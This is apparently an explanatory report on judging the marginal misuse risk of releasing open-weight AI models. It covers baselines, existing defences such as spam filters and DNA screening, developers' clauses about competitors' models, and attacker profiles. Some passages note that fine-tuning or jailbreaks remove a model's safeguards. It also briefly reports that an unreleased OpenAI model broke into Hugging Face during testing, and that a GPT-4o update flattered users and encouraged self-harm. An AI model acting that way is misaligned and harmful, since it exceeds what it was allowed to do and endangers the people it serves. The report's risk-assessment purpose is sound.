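# Assessing Existing Defences Against AI Misuse Before Releasing Open-Weight Models

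## What open weights change and what marginal risk means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with a big enough computer can then run and modify the model. Most of the best-known AI systems are instead hosted models, whose weights stay on the servers of the developer or another provider. People use them by sending requests through an app or a programming interface, where the company can monitor what they do and block it.

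A developer choosing between these arrangements for a finished model can host it first and publish the weights later, but can never take published weights back. There are still good reasons to publish. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and build on a version that no provider can alter or retire, and some safety research needs the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, describes these benefits. Publishing also gives the same freedoms to people who want to do harm.

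Before an open-weight release, a developer or regulator may ask how much harm it would add to the harm people can already do. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on defences separate from it, such as spam filters, fraud checks at banks, screening of DNA orders and the removal of abusive images.

### What publication changes

The usual starting point is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers that lists five properties distinguishing open models from closed ones. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on.) Access to open models is broader because developers can attach conditions to a download but can hardly enforce them, though users still need skill and computing power. Open models are also easier to customise. A user who has the weights can compress the model,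 prune it or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can remove the developer's safety training. Some hosted models also allow fine-tuning, with similar problems, but the developer sets the terms.

Users can also run the model on their own hardware. A hospital or a bank may want this because patient or customer data then stays on site. The remaining two properties matter most for misuse. First, nobody can rescind access. The developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. Second, the developer cannot, by default, see what anyone does with the model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for an exception. Some companies specialise in running open models for customers, and a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. The developer cannot do this for a copy on somebody's own machine.

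Early releases show how quickly developers can lose control of their models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, but published only the smallest, citing fears of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, using the nine months to study risks and give others time to adapt (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, students replicated the model independently. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Users soon got round the model's filters, and pornographic images resembling real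 people spread online. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Those weights also leaked quickly, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain.

Publishing a model's weights removes the defences that work only while the company controls access. AISI lists monitoring, classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests or answers) and bans on users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds identity checks on customers and the ability to patch or withdraw a faulty model. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off. The paper illustrates the loss with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that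 the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is an intermediate case. Its effects are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them, but they are often easy to undo. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can remove any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make removing them onerous. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

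Releasing a model's weights leaves the defences outside the model in place. A mail provider's filter checks a message the same way whether its author used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no model at all. Banks still question unusual payments, and police can still prosecute. Download sites can delist a model that someone has modified for harm. Delisting deters casual users more than determined ones, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

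### Existing risk, baseline and marginal risk

A misuse vector is a specific way of doing deliberate harm with a model. One example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or money. Phishing long predates language models, and the harm it causes without the release in question is the existing risk. Spam filters, banks' fraud checks and laws against fraud are existing defences. The baseline is the state of the world with which an analyst compares the release. Marginal risk is the risk the release adds beyond that baseline, and absolute risk is the total from all sources.

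Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 phishing emails a day and its filter stops 99% of them, so 10 arrive. A developer then releases a model that writes fluent emails, and the criminals start sending 1,500 a day. If the filter still stops 99%, 15 arrive. Measured in delivered emails, the absolute risk is now 15 a day and the marginal risk is the extra five. If the new emails also look more like legitimate ones and the filter stops only 98%, 30 arrive and the marginal risk is 20.

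Even if the filter is unchanged, a higher volume of emails can raise the harm. When a defence already works well, a small drop in its effectiveness also matters a great deal. In this example, a drop of one percentage point would do more damage by itself than a 50 per cent rise in the number of emails.

The result also depends on the baseline, and analysts disagree about whether to compare a release with web search, hosted models or the open models already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a large increase in overall risk. A developer who looks only at each release's marginal risk may therefore approve a long series of releases that each seem harmless.

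### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst goes through it separately for each misuse vector:

1. Threat identification: name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
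3. Existing defences: describe how society already protects itself, through technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add, given the risk and the defences already in place.
5. Ease of defending against new risks: judge how far people can adapt old defences or build new ones to meet the addition.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the analysis takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve or attackers will adapt.

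The fourth step cannot start without the third. Once an analyst knows the defences, they can place a worrying capability in one of a few groups. It may duplicate something people can already do, as when a model repeats biology that is on Wikipedia. It may be new but already covered by an existing defence. Kapoor and colleagues cite the phishing filters in email services and operating systems, which work on both human and machine text. Or it may get past the defences or overwhelm them, as AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police units that investigate it. Those units could handle each image as well as before and still have too few staff for the volume.

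The fifth step also depends on the third because judging how easily a defence will adapt requires knowing what it is, who runs it and what it relies on. A mail provider that sees billions of messages can retrain its filter on new kinds of phishing, whereas a law against fraud can change only as fast as a legislature can amend it. Defenders may use open models themselves, for example to build better detectors of disinformation or to find flaws in software before attackers do.

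A shortfall at the third step therefore weakens the steps that follow. If an analyst writes only that "spam filters exist", any claim about whether they will contain the new risk is a guess. Kapoor and colleagues ask how effective and sufficient the defences are, but they do not prescribe a unit for measuring this, though a success rate is the natural candidate.

### What a success rate is and where it comes from

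A defence's success rate is the share of harmful attempts it stops. The imaginary filter above stopped 990 of 1,000, so its success rate is 99 per cent. Security researchers often publish the opposite figure, the attack success rate, which is higher when the defence is worse, so it helps to check which one a source reports.

They should also check how many attempts a reported success rate allows. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' figures for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model will read. Those figures give the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts. A defence that stops 90 per cent of single tries would stop all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, if the tries were independent, so either figure could accurately describe the same defence.

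Figures of this kind usually come from one of four sources. The first is a controlled test, in which researchers attack a defence themselves. They know exactly how many attempts they made, but the conditions are less realistic. For example, AISI measures how far models can carry a cyberattack through simulated computer networks, and it cautions that these lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms found in a well-guarded company. A model's progress there is much stronger evidence of its skill than of how often a real company would stop it.

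Operational records, by contrast, such as a mail provider's logs or a bank's list of blocked payments, involve real attackers but include only what the defence noticed. Incident counts come from victims, police or journalists, and they mostly cover attacks that defences failed to stop. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2020 count of more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, produced by a Telegram bot running on an older kind of image-altering software. The count shows the scale of the abuse, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out any images that defences prevented. Where no counts exist, analysts rely on expert estimates, whose accuracy depends on how much of the problem the experts can see.

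The total number of attempts is usually unknown, because attackers hide and a filter treats any attempt it misses as ordinary mail. If recipients report two of the ten phishing emails that got through in the earlier example, the provider's records will show 990 blocked emails and two failures, a success rate of 99.8 per cent. The true rate is only slightly lower, at 99 per cent, but there were five times as many failures as the provider knows about.

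OpenAI ran into the same problem when it looked for misuse of GPT-2. Its staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse of the model. Solaiman and colleagues interpreted this cautiously. They had sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, and the top tier, which includes state-backed groups, was both the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe. The monitoring covered only people who discuss their plans in public.

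Publishing the weights makes misuse even harder to count. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for suspicious requests, but use of an open model leaves no central record. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study risks and weigh drawbacks against benefits. Bengio and colleagues found that individual cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and sexual imagery are well documented, but systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms are limited.

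### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. A release that only matches the best existing open model adds little, but one that matches a more capable hosted model gives attackers abilities they could previously use only under the hosting company's supervision. This is why it matters how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

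Open models now trail closed ones by months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open one. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index for early 2026.

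These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests, though third parties that host open models incorrectly may have inflated the lag on private tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also reported in *The Epoch Brief* that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks taken from Epoch's own work, where closed models did best. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so open models are more than 93 days behind the true frontier.

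For misuse, the lag in a particular skill matters more than the average lag, and cyberattack skills are the best studied. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag using a different index, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. The most recent test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest network AISI set. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the cyber capability of openly available models had risen. Defenders therefore get roughly the same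 few months of notice as before, but the attacks they must prepare for are more capable.

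## Choosing what a release is compared with

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, and its testers find that people with little training complete 60 per cent of the steps in some harmful task when the model helps them. The table gives imaginary results for the same people without the release, under seven baselines.

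| What people have without the release | Steps completed | Apparent addition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all, only books and their own knowledge | 10% | 50 |
| Web search | 20% | 40 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 25% | 35 |
| The same new model, hosted with safeguards | 35% | 25 |
| The developer's previous model | 45% | 15 |
| A competitor's hosted model | 50% | 10 |
| The best weights already public | 57% | 3 |

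Every subtraction in the table is correct, but a reader who saw only the top row would think the model was a serious danger, while someone who saw only the bottom row would think it posed very little.

### The baselines in use

Comparing a model with a no-AI baseline measures everything AI contributes to the task, including what older models already contributed. Web search is the closest approximation to that baseline that testers can easily set up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering the company's legal duties in California and the EU, places models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines in its lowest tier of chemical and biological risk.

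An analyst can also compare a release with what was available in a chosen year. For its next tier, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly defines one weapons threshold relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT launched between those dates, in November 2022, so the two fixed baselines can lead to different answers.

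Comparing a model with the developer's previous one helps to spot sudden jumps in ability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, give the example of AISI's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But attackers can use any company's models, so the developer's previous model may not be the most capable one they already have. If the developer only hosted the old model, the comparison also combines two changes: the new model is more capable, and the developer can no longer control how it is used once the weights are released.

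A developer can separate the effect of publishing the weights from that of the model's underlying ability by using a hosted release of the same model as the baseline. Both releases have the same underlying ability, so the remaining difference comes from publishing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for this comparison because its second step includes hosted models in the baseline.

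Another developer's hosted model is an unstable baseline because the developer can patch, restrict or withdraw it, whereas weights that are already public will remain available. Williams and colleagues also list human performance on specific tasks as a baseline, but it is better for judging a model's skill than for judging what a release adds.

The choice of baseline also decides which state of the defences an analyst treats as normal. The earlier phishing filter let through 10 of 1,000 emails a day, a success rate of 99 per cent. Suppose earlier open models have already cut that rate to 98 per cent, and a new release would cut it to 97.9. Compared with the models already public, the release means the filter lets through one more email a day, 21 instead of 20. Compared with the time before language models, the filter lets through 11 more, ten of them because of earlier releases. An analyst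 who uses the later baseline leaves those ten out of the calculation.

An analyst can also mix baselines by accident. If they compare a model with the AI available in 2023 but use this year's success rates for the filters, any improvement in the filters since 2023 will hide some of what the models have added.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025), a workshop paper, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology. The label is loose, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers do not consistently specify which type they use.

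OpenAI's 2026 document includes a date in its middle biological tier, but not in its lowest cyberattack tier, which covers models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources". If those resources include open-weight models, a more capable model can qualify for the lowest tier each time somebody publishes stronger weights; otherwise, the standard stays roughly where it was. The wording doesn't make clear which is meant, and this choice accounts for most of the difference between the top and bottom of the table above.

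### Company clauses on competitors' models

Many large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out what capabilities they would consider dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities would require. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a company might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

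These clauses matter for open-weight releases even when the company keeps its own weights private. A published model is the easiest rival to cite, since anyone can test it and nobody can recall it. One developer's open release can therefore give others a reason to relax their precautions. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility about Meta's models.

OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, introduced one. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its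 claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". Fortune's summary omits most of the conditions, but it is right that the policy had become more permissive.

The clause may not last. OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had found that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, but still linked to the April 2025 update.

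Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first policy, from September 2023, let it loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

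A February 2026 rewrite replaced that clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It permits arguments from marginal risk but adds requirements for using them. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by citing other developers, it must describe how their capabilities and safeguards compare with its own. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation.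 When the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic must report the remaining absolute risk for each threat whether or not it argues from marginal risk.

The other four companies' clauses, as they stood in October 2025, were less detailed. Google DeepMind had removed a line from its February 2025 framework that made its adoption of the protocols depend on what others did. It could still relax the security around a model if the model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security, or if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. According to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong,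 Google DeepMind had earlier that year used a comparison with widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", a condition that the September passage drops.

Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and classed a model as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Microsoft considered the uplift a model gives beyond available tools, which it said include open-weight models. Amazon asked about uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think this phrase might cover other models, which is a fair but uncertain reading.

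### What a company would have to verify

A company that cites a rival's model to justify lowering its own safeguards needs to know that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this.

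Developers have trouble judging even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on public documents that exaggerate performance or report tests it cannot compare with its own. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because rivals keep some of them confidential and a model's behaviour may not reveal measures its developer took before release.

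Both tasks are easier when the rival model's weights are public. An analyst can download them, run the same tests on both models and see how well the refusals hold up after further training. Outsiders can therefore best check comparisons with other open-weight models, which are also the comparisons that matter most for an open-weight release.

Estimating the effect on total risk is difficult whichever kind of model the rival has. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for misuse to stay level: criminals know about the rival's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt all three. A release from a famous developer may reach people who had never heard of an equally capable model from a smaller one. A model that is easier to run may reach people who could not get the other one working. Two models with different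 strengths may do more together than either can alone. So a release that scores the same on benchmarks as the best public weights can still add risk that the benchmark comparison would not show.

EU rules only partly settle what a release may be compared with. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the details of the AI Act, separates safety measures (Commitment 5) from security measures (Commitment 6), such as protecting weights from theft. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as allowing companies to assess security risks relative to open models, but they find it unclear whether companies may do the same for safety risks. The security provision makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anybody can download. But it has little bearing on a developer about to publish its own weights, since nobody will need to steal them. The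 ambiguity about safety risks matters far more for such a release.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator approves every release that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over whatever is already public. If each release goes to the limit, the risk will have risen by 63 per cent after ten releases and 165 per cent after twenty, although every release complied with the rule. Five developers publishing two such models a year each would reach ten releases in a year. A developer that wanted to publish a model well over the limit could also do so by first releasing a series of models that each stay within it.

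Alaga and Chen argue that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look incrementally safe while the risks from all of them together become unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, calls this "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in risk can accumulate.

The decline can also be sudden. Williams and colleagues also describe a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The lower baseline is permanent if the company that started the race published its model's weights, whereas a company that only hosts its model can restore the safeguards and let the baseline recover.

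Some critics reject low marginal risk as a reason to release a model, whatever the baseline. They argue that in most areas of life, people are not allowed to endanger others just because somebody else already does. They also object that the calculation treats other developers' behaviour as fixed, when developers and governments could agree on limits for every developer.

Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each owner's marginal contribution is zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Meta's definition of a critical model has the same weakness. If two public models can each make an attack possible, the attack would not depend on either "particular model", and neither would meet the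 threshold.

This objection is a strong argument against releasing a model just because its marginal risk is small, but a weaker one against measuring marginal risk, since a regulator who wants to limit total risk still needs to know how much each release adds.

### Replies to the objection

One defence of marginal risk is that analysts can measure it. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about AI systems that replace an existing process. It argues that comparing the new system with the old one is more practical than computing absolute risk, because the information needed to grade either system is often late, expensive or unobtainable. This argument applies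 only partly to open weights, because a newly published model adds to the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

Another reply is that withholding a model prevents little misuse if equally capable weights are already public. Attackers can use those weights instead, while honest users lose whatever advantages the new model has. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models before releasing it. This reply is much weaker when the only equally capable models are hosted and supervised, which will often be the case because open models trail closed ones.

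Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument. If one developer pauses to add safeguards and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real. They also think Anthropic's new policy makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though on balance they prefer it to commitments the company would not keep. They point out that the old clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Any developer that wants to release a model has the same incentive when it picks a baseline.

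A fixed-date baseline prevents this drift. If the regulator in the earlier example measured its 5 per cent allowance from 2023, a first release could use all of it, and a later model that added another 5 per cent would fail, however many models rivals had published in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum objects that this could handicap developers whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that no company could sustain it for long without common standards. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a fixed baseline ignores.

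It also gets harder each year to recreate the tools of 2021 for a control group, especially now that search engines answer with AI. And a comparison with a fixed date doesn't show a developer what withholding a model would achieve, because the model could fail the test badly while several equally dangerous ones were available to download.

A developer can use both kinds of baseline. Anthropic uses 2023 models to define a danger threshold, then allows arguments about competitors when it decides whether to proceed, with the extra reporting and approval described above. Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they are using and to be more open about risk factors. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to set a threshold for unacceptable risk whichever baseline is used.

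### The transport comparison

Comparing a new technology with existing ones is normal in other industries. Under the European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention it as a precedent for marginal risk, but it works quite differently from the AI companies' clauses on competitors. When a safer signalling system becomes the state of the art, the next one has to match it, so the standard rises. The AI companies' clauses let a company relax its safeguards towards those of a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

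OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it, because the least careful developer still sets the level that OpenAI must exceed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something closer to the transport rule. Developers would commit to standards as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards for others to make the comparison. Whether this would limit the risk depends on whether the baseline is set by the developer with the best safeguards or the one with the worst.

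Even a strict version of the rule would be hard to apply to open weights, because nobody can calculate an accident rate for a downloaded model the way a railway can from its counts of passengers and accidents. An analyst who wants to show that a new release is "at least as safe" as an old one therefore has to argue from the models' capabilities and the defences against their misuse.

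## Listing the defences against a given threat

After choosing a baseline, an analyst has to list the defences that already exist there. A single list for "cyberattacks" would be too broad to use. Spam filters and staff training can stop a phishing email, but not an intruder who has found a flaw in a company's web server. Kapoor and colleagues treat finding flaws in software and writing malware as separate risks, each needing its own analysis, and complain that researchers who write about the cybersecurity risks of open models "often club together different threats".

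*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes a path from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to a wider impact. It suggests fixing one point on this path and working outwards from it. An analyst might start with the harm of unauthorised access to a company's computers, then consider what could lead to it, such as phishing or a dishonest employee, and what impact it might have, such as stolen data or damage to a power station. Each route has its own defences, so the analyst needs a separate list for each.

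How well a defence works also depends on the attacker. The threat of prison may deter a student who is curious about hacking, but it means little to an intelligence officer whose government ordered the attack.

### Who the attacker is

The simplest published scheme made specifically for open-weight releases has four tiers. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish:

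- Ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams, who have the engineers to retrain a model fully and build automated systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors, whose expertise, private data, money and computing power are comparable to a developer's.

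Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified copy, which ordinary users can then download. An analyst who counts refusal training as a defence against ordinary users is therefore assuming that nobody more skilled will release such a copy.

According to the same framework, the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse at the frontier is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The cost of hardware may keep ordinary users from using a very large model even after someone has removed its safeguards, but that protection would disappear if a third party hosted the modified version cheaply.

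*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University dated June 2026, gives a more detailed scheme. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four. The money levels run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time levels from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang based the money levels partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money.

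Two example profiles give more detail than the label "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with little money but access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and better AI skills, know little about their target, and want to be paid within a week. Zhang uses the profiles to design tests of a model's capabilities. The researcher needs help with planning more than with facts, while the criminals need facts about their target.

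The profiles also help an analyst list defences. A bank might defeat the criminals, who are in a hurry, by holding a suspicious payment for several days. Delay would do much less against the researcher, so the analyst would look instead at who controls the laboratory and its supplies.

The profiles also show that such descriptions are easy to get wrong. Zhang says the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, but assigns them the second level of technical skill, which is for people who run models themselves. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang assigns it the level for infrastructure that attackers control directly. The taxonomy covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an analyst studying romance scams or fake nude images would have to adapt it.

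Even so, it is more specific than what most companies publish. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker for either kind of threat. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "medium-skilled" actors but only briefly hinted at what those terms meant. Magic, a small developer, gave the most concrete description, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of the kind. Z.AI's four tiers have since partly filled that gap.

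If two laboratories assume different attackers, their estimates of marginal risk can't be compared, even when they use the same model and baseline. For example, one may correctly report a large uplift for novices and the other a small uplift for experts.

### Ways of sorting defences

Kapoor and colleagues' division into technical and legal defences is easy to apply but leaves some measures, such as staff training, without an obvious place. It also doesn't show when each defence acts, so an analyst may be reassured by a list of five technical measures that all start working only after the victim has lost their money.

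Other catalogues sort defences by the stage of the harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "misuse chain" with three links. Society can limit the capabilities an attacker needs, reduce the harm once the misuse has happened, or respond afterwards. The first link includes capabilities that have nothing to do with AI. For instance, flooding a social network with propaganda requires accounts that look authentic, so identity checks on new accounts belong on the list of defences.

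Their example of a response began in 2019, when a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. Partly because of this, the US government's portal for public comments now has security measures such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from bots.

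Bernardi and colleagues first set aside every measure that changes which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. They call the rest adaptation and divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, using "defence" in a narrower sense than usual. Their main example is a criminal who sends targeted phishing emails to an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff, warn them about suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files (defence). It can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files can't trust them (remedy).

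This division suits open-weight releases because the measures Bernardi and colleagues set aside, such as monitoring and terms of service, are largely the ones a developer loses by publishing the weights.

The two schemes classify punishment differently. Anderljung and Hazell treat it as a response, since courts act after a crime, while Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance, because the threat of a penalty is meant to prevent the crime. Either choice is reasonable, but an analyst who merges the two catalogues could count the same law twice.

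Bengio and colleagues use a third scheme, which groups measures by how they help society deal with a shock. Some measures resist the shock by making it less likely or less severe. Others absorb it by keeping essential services running. A third group helps society recover by restoring normal life, and a fourth helps it adapt by changing the system so that the next shock does less damage. The table gives their examples for three kinds of harm.

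| Harm | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening DNA orders; checking who the customers are | Contact tracing, quarantine and early detection networks | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |
| Cyberattacks | Extra login checks; regular searches for weaknesses | Isolating infected systems while backups keep critical services going | Rebuilding from offline backups without paying a ransom | Incentives for better security; incident reporting |
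| Synthetic media, fraud and manipulation | Media literacy; disclosure that content is synthetic | Detecting and labelling synthetic content in real time | Corrections and notices to those affected | Legal liability for undisclosed or unauthorised synthetic content |

The categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and the examples come from experience with threats that did not involve AI. The table is most useful for finding gaps. For example, a list with only DNA screening and customer checks is missing defences that would help after an attack succeeds.

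The list also includes defences that can't be measured by a success rate. A stockpile of antibiotics, for example, reduces the number of people who die in a successful attack but doesn't stop any attacks. An analyst could instead measure how many people it could treat and how quickly.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about whether any of these measures work against harms involving AI. Many are at an early stage or have never been systematically evaluated. Results may also vary with a community's language, location and income, so a media literacy course that helps in one country may not help in another.

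Defences can also depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, and flights continued to run late. An analyst who listed the airports' recovery plans without looking at the railways would have been too optimistic.

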